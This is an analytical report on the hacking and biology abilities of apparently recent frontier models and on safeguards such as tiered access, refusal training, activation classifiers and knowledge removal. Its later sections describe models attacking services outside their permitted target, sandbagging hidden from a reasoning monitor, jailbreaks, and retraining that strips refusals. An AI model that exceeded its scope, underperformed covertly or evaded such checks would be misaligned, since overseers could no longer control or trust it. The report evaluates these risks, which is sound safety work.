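GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on only two of the four tests OpenAI reported in August. These were ExploitGym and a test of finding unknown flaws in current software and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that grades vulnerability reports, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. On ExploitBench, which gives the model less information about the flaw, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, but doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

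GPT-6 Cyber looks like a more consistent improvement. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 40.3 per cent of the flaws present (its recall) in a test of breaking into web applications, against 32 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse.

In the launch results, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, almost six times the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited with the same testing system. Because this compares the new specialist model with the old general one, it mixes the effect of cyber training with everything else that changed between the two generations. A count for Astra on the same flaws would separate them.

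The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the kernel bug hunt at $1.2 million. If that covers all the work, each working exploit cost about $1,270. A small criminal group could afford that, so for an attack of this kind the obstacle would be getting hold of the model.

### Able but unwilling

The two GPT-5.6 models differ far more in which requests they carry out than in skill. OpenAI put together a set of sensitive requests, such as building exploit chains, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them, and standard Sol completed 1.5 per cent. Their scores on ExploitGym, which OpenAI uses to measure skill, are less than two points apart.

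One sample request asked for a Mac program to bypass the system's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Sol refused, as did the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3 per cent of the whole set. Sol already had most of the skill, so a reader who saw only the completion rates would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had turned a harmless model into a dangerous one.

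Daybreak lets vetted defenders past these refusals by degrees. Its Blue tier removes only the outside filters, not the refusals that OpenAI trained into the general model, and its Red tier provides the specialist. The Astra card and the August announcement give these completion rates:

| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue tier | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
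| Simulated attacks on a client's systems | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| The set of advanced, sensitive requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

With Blue access, both models also completed every request to find, analyse or patch a flaw. The Blue tier therefore allows defenders to do nearly everything up to the proof of concept, but not the most aggressive work. For GPT-6 Cyber on the Red tier, Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports 96 per cent for building exploits and 97 per cent for authorised attacks.

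Refusals can also distort comparisons of skill. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused every one. Fewer refusals may also explain part of GPT-5.5-Cyber's earlier 13.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing GPT-5.5-Cyber as "more permissive and more capable" when it updated the model in June.

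GPT-5.6-Cyber also shows how easily further training can remove refusals. OpenAI started with a model that refused nearly all of these requests and trained it until it refused only 5 per cent. Someone who stole Sol's or Astra's weights could try the same thing, though probably less skilfully. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra, which is sensible because the model's safety in public use depends on refusals and filters.

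### General ability and hacking from Sol to Astra

Astra is 12 points better at writing exploits than Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but hardly better on one widely used measure of general ability. OpenAI's launch page gives Sol 60.9 and Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Going by this index alone, general progress does not seem to explain Astra's gain in hacking, since one would expect it to raise other skills too.

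The results look different on individual tests. The last column of this table shows the change in the odds of success, as in the comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6.

| Test | Task | Sol | Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Life science | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
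| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a described flaw into an exploit | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Take over V8 or Chrome | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out a program from its binary | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |

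Results on the four hacking tests at the bottom improved by 1.5 to 5.8 times, while the other five ranged from no improvement to 8.3 times, so hacking doesn't stand out. Astra seems to have become better at sustaining long, fiddly computer work, such as reverse engineering a binary. The index may give such tasks little weight.

OpenAI built the test on recent flaws because it no longer trusted the older one. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from 2024 and used that to take over the engine. The new set has only 20 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The launch table also gives Sol 5.5 per cent, which would make the improvement look much larger, but according to a footnote, a turn limit lowered that score, and Sol reached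 11.5 per cent when it hit the limits less often.

The launch page allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's models as well. The scores for Fable on ExploitGym come from Mythos.

| Model | General index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 30.3% |

Among the strongest models of autumn 2026, a high general score was a poor guide to exploit skill. Opus 5 ranks second on the general index but last at exploits, as expected if leaving out cyber training works. Astra ranks fourth on the index and first at exploits. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, whereas Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Five models within five points of each other are not enough to establish a correlation, and OpenAI ran its own two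 models without the six-hour time limit, though it says this made little difference.

### Biology hardly moved

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI rates Astra High, as it did Sol, and the two models score about the same on several of the tests meant to detect Critical ability. OpenAI also ran some of these tests on a version of Astra without refusals, to measure skills that its models normally refuse to use.

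Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 at predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, both below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.600. The refusal-free Astra scored 0.45 and Sol 0.43 at ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, where the warning level is 0.75. Astra improved more at predicting how mutations change a human protein, from 0.30 to 0.40, but remained below the warning level of 0.60.

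SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both models independently. Astra set a record of 57.8 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, but scored lower than Sol on another test (61.6 against 67.6) and about the same at evading biosecurity screening (0.728 against 0.726). Astra was clearly better than Sol at rebuilding published biological AI models from the papers that describe them, which is largely a programming task. It reached 83 per cent of the original performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol.

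From one OpenAI flagship model to the next, hacking ability improved a lot and dangerous biology ability very little. The LifeSciBench score shows that harmless biology ability also stayed flat, so safety work does not explain the difference. The pattern suggests that abilities improve unevenly, and that a developer who focuses on long computer tasks gets a model that is better at hacking but about the same at biology.

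Low biology scores also need more careful interpretation than high hacking scores, because a model can score low by refusing to answer. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted Astra's 16 refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. If Astra had answered every question, its score would have been somewhere between the two.

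### The grounds for the Critical rating

The hacking level OpenAI assigns a model depends on whether it can break into hardened targets by itself, and benchmarks of known flaws aren't enough to determine this. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system kernel to attack, along with the source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts monitored the tests for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas.

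Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench, got more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. The successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

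OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A browser and a kernel are important targets, but they are only two, and the outside tester found that the hardened ones still withstood attack. OpenAI could reasonably have kept arguing for a High rating. It chose the stricter rating, which seems right because rating the model too low could be very harmful.

OpenAI's Critical rating is a poor guide to how Astra compares with other companies' models. On CyScenarioBench, Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, against 68 per cent for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic put on general sale in the same month without an equivalent label. Both models appear to have been tested on the same ten scenarios, though their token budgets may have differed.

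### Releasing Astra

GPT-5.4, released in March, was OpenAI's first general model to need safeguards for High hacking ability, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On 6 August, OpenAI's evaluators concluded that they couldn't rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra, and the company announced this the following day. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited rollout on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users were to get the model over the following days.

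The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI decide whether to release a model rated Critical. A Critical rating requires safeguards even for use inside the company, which a High rating does not. Staff write a confidential report on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules. It restricted the model's network access and set up monitoring that can alert a person to stop a job. It also required each Astra model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it as a coding agent.

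OpenAI trained the public version harder against jailbreaks and gave it a second, stricter set of refusals for accounts that look risky. A classifier reads the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probe for Fable, and pauses a suspicious answer while a second check determines whether to block it. The public version helps with code review and patching but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

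Four private firms attacked these safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria require a method that unlocks a broad range of forbidden work without making the model worse at it, so a method that yields one exploit wouldn't necessarily count. OpenAI's automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the filter's rules, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations for them. As with Fable, the testing shows that the filter is hard to break but that people with enough access and patience can break it.

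The delay's impact is hard to assess. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the release, but the company's statement gave no original date, so we know only that 27 days passed between the warning and the launch. The lasting burdens are easier to identify. Monitoring agents takes significant computing power, and one measured part of the jailbreak testing took about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI also warns customers that the extra checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

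OpenAI justifies releasing such a model by arguing that defenders need it before attackers have something similar. There is good evidence that defenders benefit. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, even though several earlier AI models had already searched the browser. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. But OpenAI's own researchers found those flaws using a restricted model. The result strongly supports Daybreak but gives little support for selling Astra to everyone, because the public version won't do that kind of work.

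The case for wide access can also no longer rely on the claim that OpenAI's models are better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI made that claim for GPT-5.6 in July, but eight weeks later it described Astra as able to find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems. If the public release of Astra is justified, it is because its filters work and because the model is useful for much work unrelated to security.

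Some security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the Blue tier's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is fair for the standard version of Astra, which completes 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof of concept. With Blue access it completes 92 per cent, so the complaint then applies mainly to people who can't get approval quickly and to the most advanced work. Whether attackers are ahead also depends on how good the open models are, because a stronger model may be more useful even with restrictions.

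The opposite worry is that anyone with a subscription could now use a model's Critical ability by finding one good jailbreak. OpenAI concedes in its threat model that a user can split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several sessions and accounts, which a filter on single conversations will miss. It looks for such patterns across accounts, but only OpenAI can see how well that works, and the safeguards report behind the decision remains internal. Anthropic came to a different view in November, when it paused its own general releases.

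Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of what it could do in the wrong hands. The model scores 6 points higher on ExploitGym than the generally available one. Its tighter access reflects how much more readily it complies with cyber requests, much more than its small advantage in skill.

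### Cheaper models

GPT-5.6 offers little evidence that general ability and hacking skill can separate in a developer's cheaper models. OpenAI treated all three sizes as High for hacking, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It did tailor the safeguards, giving the new activation classifiers to Sol and Terra but not to Luna.

The GPT-6 family offers a sharper test of whether general ability and exploit ability can be separated. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September, and says that a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes close to Astra. If a model nearly matched Astra in general work but stayed well below it at exploits, that would be good evidence of separation. A lower rating alone would not be enough, because the levels are so broad. The comparison would need ExploitGym scores for both models, with the filters off and the same token limit.

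Google has also launched a general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a cyber version, 3.8 Flash Cyber. OpenAI's launch table shows Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7 on the general index, close behind Sol, but lists no hacking scores for it.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Even when nobody is misusing it, a capable agent can break into something it wasn't asked to touch, perhaps because that looks like the quickest way to finish its task. OpenAI noted in July that GPT-5.6 seldom went beyond what users intended, but did so more often than GPT-5.5.

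To measure this, OpenAI adapted ExploitGym by adding a service outside the permitted target. Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the forbidden service in 48.2 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Among the cyber-trained models, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.5 per cent of runs without special instructions and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. A model can therefore get better at hacking and also at staying within its permitted target. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

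Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. AISI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning far better than Sol can, but didn't test whether Astra uses this ability to escape monitoring. There is no evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably detect such underperformance, which weakens any future claim that a model is safe because it scored badly.

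Good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers offers little protection against a model exceeding its scope, because the user may have asked for nothing wrong, and the defenders OpenAI trusts most use its most capable hacking models with the fewest refusals.

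## Removing dangerous knowledge during training: experiments in biology

The filters on Fable and Astra leave the dangerous skill inside the model. Some researchers, working mostly on biology, have instead tried to produce models that lack dangerous knowledge, meaning particular facts, such as which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A skill, such as finding out why a program crashes, is harder to remove because a model learns it from many kinds of text, so there is no set of documents to delete.

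A developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, or use unlearning to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Another option is localised training, in which the model trains on the documents, but what it learns from them goes into a small group of parameters that the developer deletes at the end.

### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning is the cheapest of these methods because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. For a while it also looked promising. In 2024, researchers published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, along with an unlearning method called RMU. The questions cover subjects close to weapons work without revealing anything dangerous. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

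RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations towards a meaningless pattern, while ordinary text keeps them close to their original values. The model then does badly on WMDP but about as well as before on most other subjects.

Later tests found that methods of this kind mostly hide the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo the existing protections within several hundred steps of further training, where each step is a small adjustment of the parameters after a batch of text. They also tested circuit breaking, a newer method that scrambles how the model processes hazardous text, and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection. An attacker therefore wouldn't need any text about weapons, and a company that retrained the model on its own documents might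 undo the protection by accident.

The benchmark had a flaw too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46 per cent, so a model could get that score without knowing any biology. They made a harder version by dropping the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

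### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a protection that would survive retraining, so they kept hazardous documents out of the training data from the start. Their full filter has two stages. In the first, a language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and cleared any with fewer than two, which made up about 92 per cent of the main training set. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents to separate the hazardous ones from harmless biology. Together, the two stages used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

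The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data. The strongest filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so any difference in knowledge came from the content of the data.

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answer options, they scored no better than chance on the hazardous questions. They showed no loss of ability outside biology. Filtering also withstood an attacker's retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods had.

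Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted real weapons knowledge instead of a harmless proxy would need expert help to assemble the text. These obstacles would stop a lone amateur more readily than a state.

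The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, in addition to withholding the hazardous material. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, which is another reason to be careful with multiple-choice results.

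Anthropic ran a similar experiment, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how the company scored each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model on what was left. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The company calls this a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only the part of the score above guessing:

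(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Filtering therefore left two thirds of the above-chance score intact. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien describes Anthropic's results as similar to his own. Both sets of results show that filtering can reduce hazardous knowledge without noticeable harm to other abilities, but O'Brien's models lost far more of that knowledge. He also used a blunter filter, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of the documents it removed. A stricter threshold would presumably have removed more, but Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages ordinary chemistry and biology.

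Anthropic's experiment also shows how hard it is to recognise a hazardous document. The company tested its classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when Anthropic added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Real hazardous documents apparently don't look much like the ones a language model writes.

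Both teams removed whole documents. A long article on vaccines may contain one dangerous paragraph, so filtering by document means either losing the article or keeping the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes only the tokens related to the unwanted subject and lets the model learn from the rest. It reports a better trade-off between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than document filtering gives, even with imperfect labels, and the advantage grows with model size. A summary of the paper says that researchers from Anthropic and Stanford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After filtering, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power for models with 1.8 billion parameters, while the models kept their knowledge of related fields.

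### Confining the knowledge and deleting it

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with such a classifier therefore removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones, and leaves 2 per cent of the hazardous ones in the training data.

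Their alternative, selective gradient masking, controls where in the model the knowledge goes:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few parameters in each layer for the hazardous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them.
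4. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally and all the parameters can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method should tolerate labelling mistakes because, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a tiny model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had effectively leaked into the rest of the model.

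They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The model was worse at predicting biology text than filtered models that were equally good at other subjects. The method also made general training 5 to 6 per cent less efficient, which matters when a training run is expensive.

The retraining test indicates roughly how much knowledge was left. The original training text included about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion). After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to get back to the ordinary model's level, about two thirds of the original amount, so it was learning biology nearly from scratch. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million, less than a tenth of the original amount.

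The next table compares the biology and medicine experiments. It gives retraining in tokens rather than steps because a step in the Wikipedia experiment contained about eight times as much hazardous text as a step in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was about three times as durable as masking when measured in tokens, but would seem almost 30 times as durable when measured in steps (10,000 against 350). The experiments also used different models and tests.

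| Experiment | Parameters | Text removed | Effect on target knowledge | Effect on other abilities | Retraining on target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strongest filter | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of main training documents | Chance level when answers are scored separately | No loss seen outside biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Not disclosed ("medium") | Not given | A third of above-chance score lost | No significant loss | Not tested |
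| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Up to 1.8 billion | Selected tokens | Medicine about 7,000 times as costly to learn | Related fields preserved | Described as robust |
| Shilov and colleagues, masking | 254 million | None; parameters deleted instead | Biology text harder to predict than after filtering | Training 5–6% less efficient | Recovered after 92 million tokens |

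Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because such small models can't give meaningful answers to WMDP questions. Their result is a proof of concept and doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to help with a weapon.

If masking works at scale, it has a practical advantage over filtering because one training run yields two models, a full version before the deletion and a safer one after it. A company could give the full version to vetted biologists and sell the other to everyone else, much as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. A jailbreak that got past Fable's filter could expose dangerous knowledge, but a jailbreak of this public version would not, because the knowledge would have been deleted.

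### Would the same approach work for hacking?

Dangerous knowledge of biology is probably easier to separate from general ability than hacking skill is. Much of that knowledge consists of results that researchers had to discover by experiment, and relatively few documents contain them. Writing exploits depends more on ordinary programming skill, which nearly all programming text teaches, so a filter broad enough to remove the ability to write exploits would also make the model bad at programming.

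When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Like these tendencies, exploit writing has no small set of source documents, although it isn't a tendency itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that its classifier selects text by subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove exactly the text that improves a dangerous capability.

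But the contrast is easy to overstate, because making a pathogen also takes skill at the laboratory bench, including working out why an experiment failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a test of such troubleshooting on which the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Some of the model's ability probably comes from general reasoning about experiments, which a filter for rare facts would not remove.

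Hacking also involves specialist knowledge, such as the published attack techniques that Mythos Preview relied on. If one step of an exploit depends on such a technique, removing write-ups of it could make the whole exploit fail while leaving ordinary programming ability nearly intact. The argument makes it likely that hacking is harder to remove, but it doesn't show that removal is hopeless.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to remove hacking knowledge from four small open-weight models. The method first records a model's activations on harmless questions, including some closely related to hacking, and finds the main directions in which those activations vary. It then lets unlearning change the model only in the remaining directions. For one layer of the model, the rule is:

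*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

Here *W* is the layer's original parameter matrix, Δ*W* is the change that unlearning would make, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any activation as it is. The columns of *V* are the protected directions, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. If an activation *h* lies entirely within those directions, then *VV*ᵀ*h* = *h*, so the bracket maps *h* to zero and the layer's output is unchanged. Activations on hazardous text have components outside those directions, so unlearning can still disrupt them.

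Ronchetti reports these results for the version that trains the model to get worse at predicting hazardous passages. The tests are WMDP's hacking questions and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The losses in the last two columns count only the part of each score above what guessing would earn.

| Model | Hacking questions | General knowledge | Hacking score lost | General score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
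| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 5% | 2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 4% | None |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 77% | 73% |

Three models kept nearly all their hacking knowledge. Granite lost most of it, but also lost almost as much of its other knowledge. A second version of the method, which edits the parameters directly, was somewhat more selective on Gemma at its most aggressive setting. Gemma lost 38 per cent of its above-chance hacking score and 23 per cent of its general score, which is still a large general loss for a partial removal.

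The method did change how the models behaved. Qwen's compliance with direct hazardous requests fell from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. When one harmless example came before the request, it fell from 37.4 to 15.8 per cent. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. Ronchetti also claims that harmless abilities survive, but the measure for closely related harmless questions counts whether the model gives an answer, not whether it is right. Granite kept a nearly perfect score on that measure even though its general knowledge collapsed.

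These results fit the view that hacking is hard to separate, but they are weak evidence for it. Ronchetti changed only some parameters in the last quarter of each model's layers, so the facts may have survived elsewhere. Ronchetti also didn't compare the method with RMU or run the same removal test on biology. The experiment tested answers to quiz questions about security, not exploit writing. A fair test would apply the same filter to biology and security while training a model strong enough to write exploits, then compare the losses. Anthropic has published no such comparison for its attempt to reduce hacking skill in Opus 4.7.

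### How missing knowledge can return

A capable model might work out what the filter removed, though how much probably depends on the kind of fact. If a laboratory found by experiment that a particular mutation changes how a virus spreads, a model can't reliably deduce that result from a textbook. But it may well fill in a missing step in a standard procedure if it has learned the other steps and read about similar procedures. The more general biology a developer keeps for honest users, the more material the model has to reason from.

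The filtering experiments can't show whether a model with stronger reasoning could work out the knowledge that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had no training as assistants and answered single questions without long chains of reasoning. Such a model can score at chance on questions that a frontier model with the same gaps could partly reason out.

It is easier to show that an attacker can put knowledge back. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then retrained it on data from 110 such viruses. The retrained model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The filtering had left the model's general ability to process DNA sequences intact, so a fairly small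 amount of the right data was enough to give it some of the missing ability.

A search tool can supply knowledge without any retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with how a model uses hazardous text, even when that text is in its prompt, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstracts.

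O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a paper that the person knows how to look for, but less so for a novice who doesn't know which of 50 papers matter or how their methods fit together. For that novice, much of the model's contribution would be finding and explaining the papers.

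A company that runs the model on its own servers has some control over which documents the model can use. It could connect a database of sensitive biology only for approved scientists. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect whatever documents they like.

### From small models to released ones

The largest of these experiments with a published model size used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the masking experiments used far smaller models. None of the experiments tested whether a model can lose dangerous biology knowledge and still do frontier-level research in mathematics, software or medicine. A small model may show no loss on general tests because it never had the advanced abilities that depend on the missing material.

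Results could be better or worse in larger models. Token-level filtering became more effective as models grew, and masking leaked less, though Shilov and colleagues measured leakage only between 8 million and 64 million parameters. But they also cite research suggesting that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model grows. Larger training sets contain more hazardous documents, so a filter with the same error rate lets more of them through. A filter that misses 2 per cent of such documents would leave 200 in the data if there were 10,000 to begin with, and 20,000 if there were a million.

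Some developers filter the training data for models they release. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it removed harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The article also reports that OpenAI has hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 among the documents that mention filtering, but say no developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Their co-author Stella Biderman told Fortune that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

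Even after the filtering, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. The filtering may still have reduced the risk, but Anthropic released no unfiltered version for comparison.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company decided not to rely on this approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, and broader filtering gave mixed results. To make its models unhelpful to an attacker, the company would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. Anthropic prefers classifiers, which it can update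 when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much useful biology knowledge the broader filters removed or how hard Anthropic tried to limit that loss. His account is still the most direct report from a frontier developer, and it is considerably less encouraging than the results from small models. The trade-off he describes also depends on having classifiers to fall back on. OpenAI can't enforce classifiers on copies of gpt-oss that people run on their own machines, so it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

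## gpt-oss: judging added risk when the weights are public

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, fits on a single high-end chip, and scored close to OpenAI's closed model o4-mini on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Because OpenAI could not control downloaded copies, it had to justify the release based on what the model could do after an attacker had removed every safeguard.

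In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in hazardous biology. It answered no to both. The first question concerns an absolute level of danger, while the second concerns marginal risk, the danger added to what attackers already had.

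### Retraining the model to do harm

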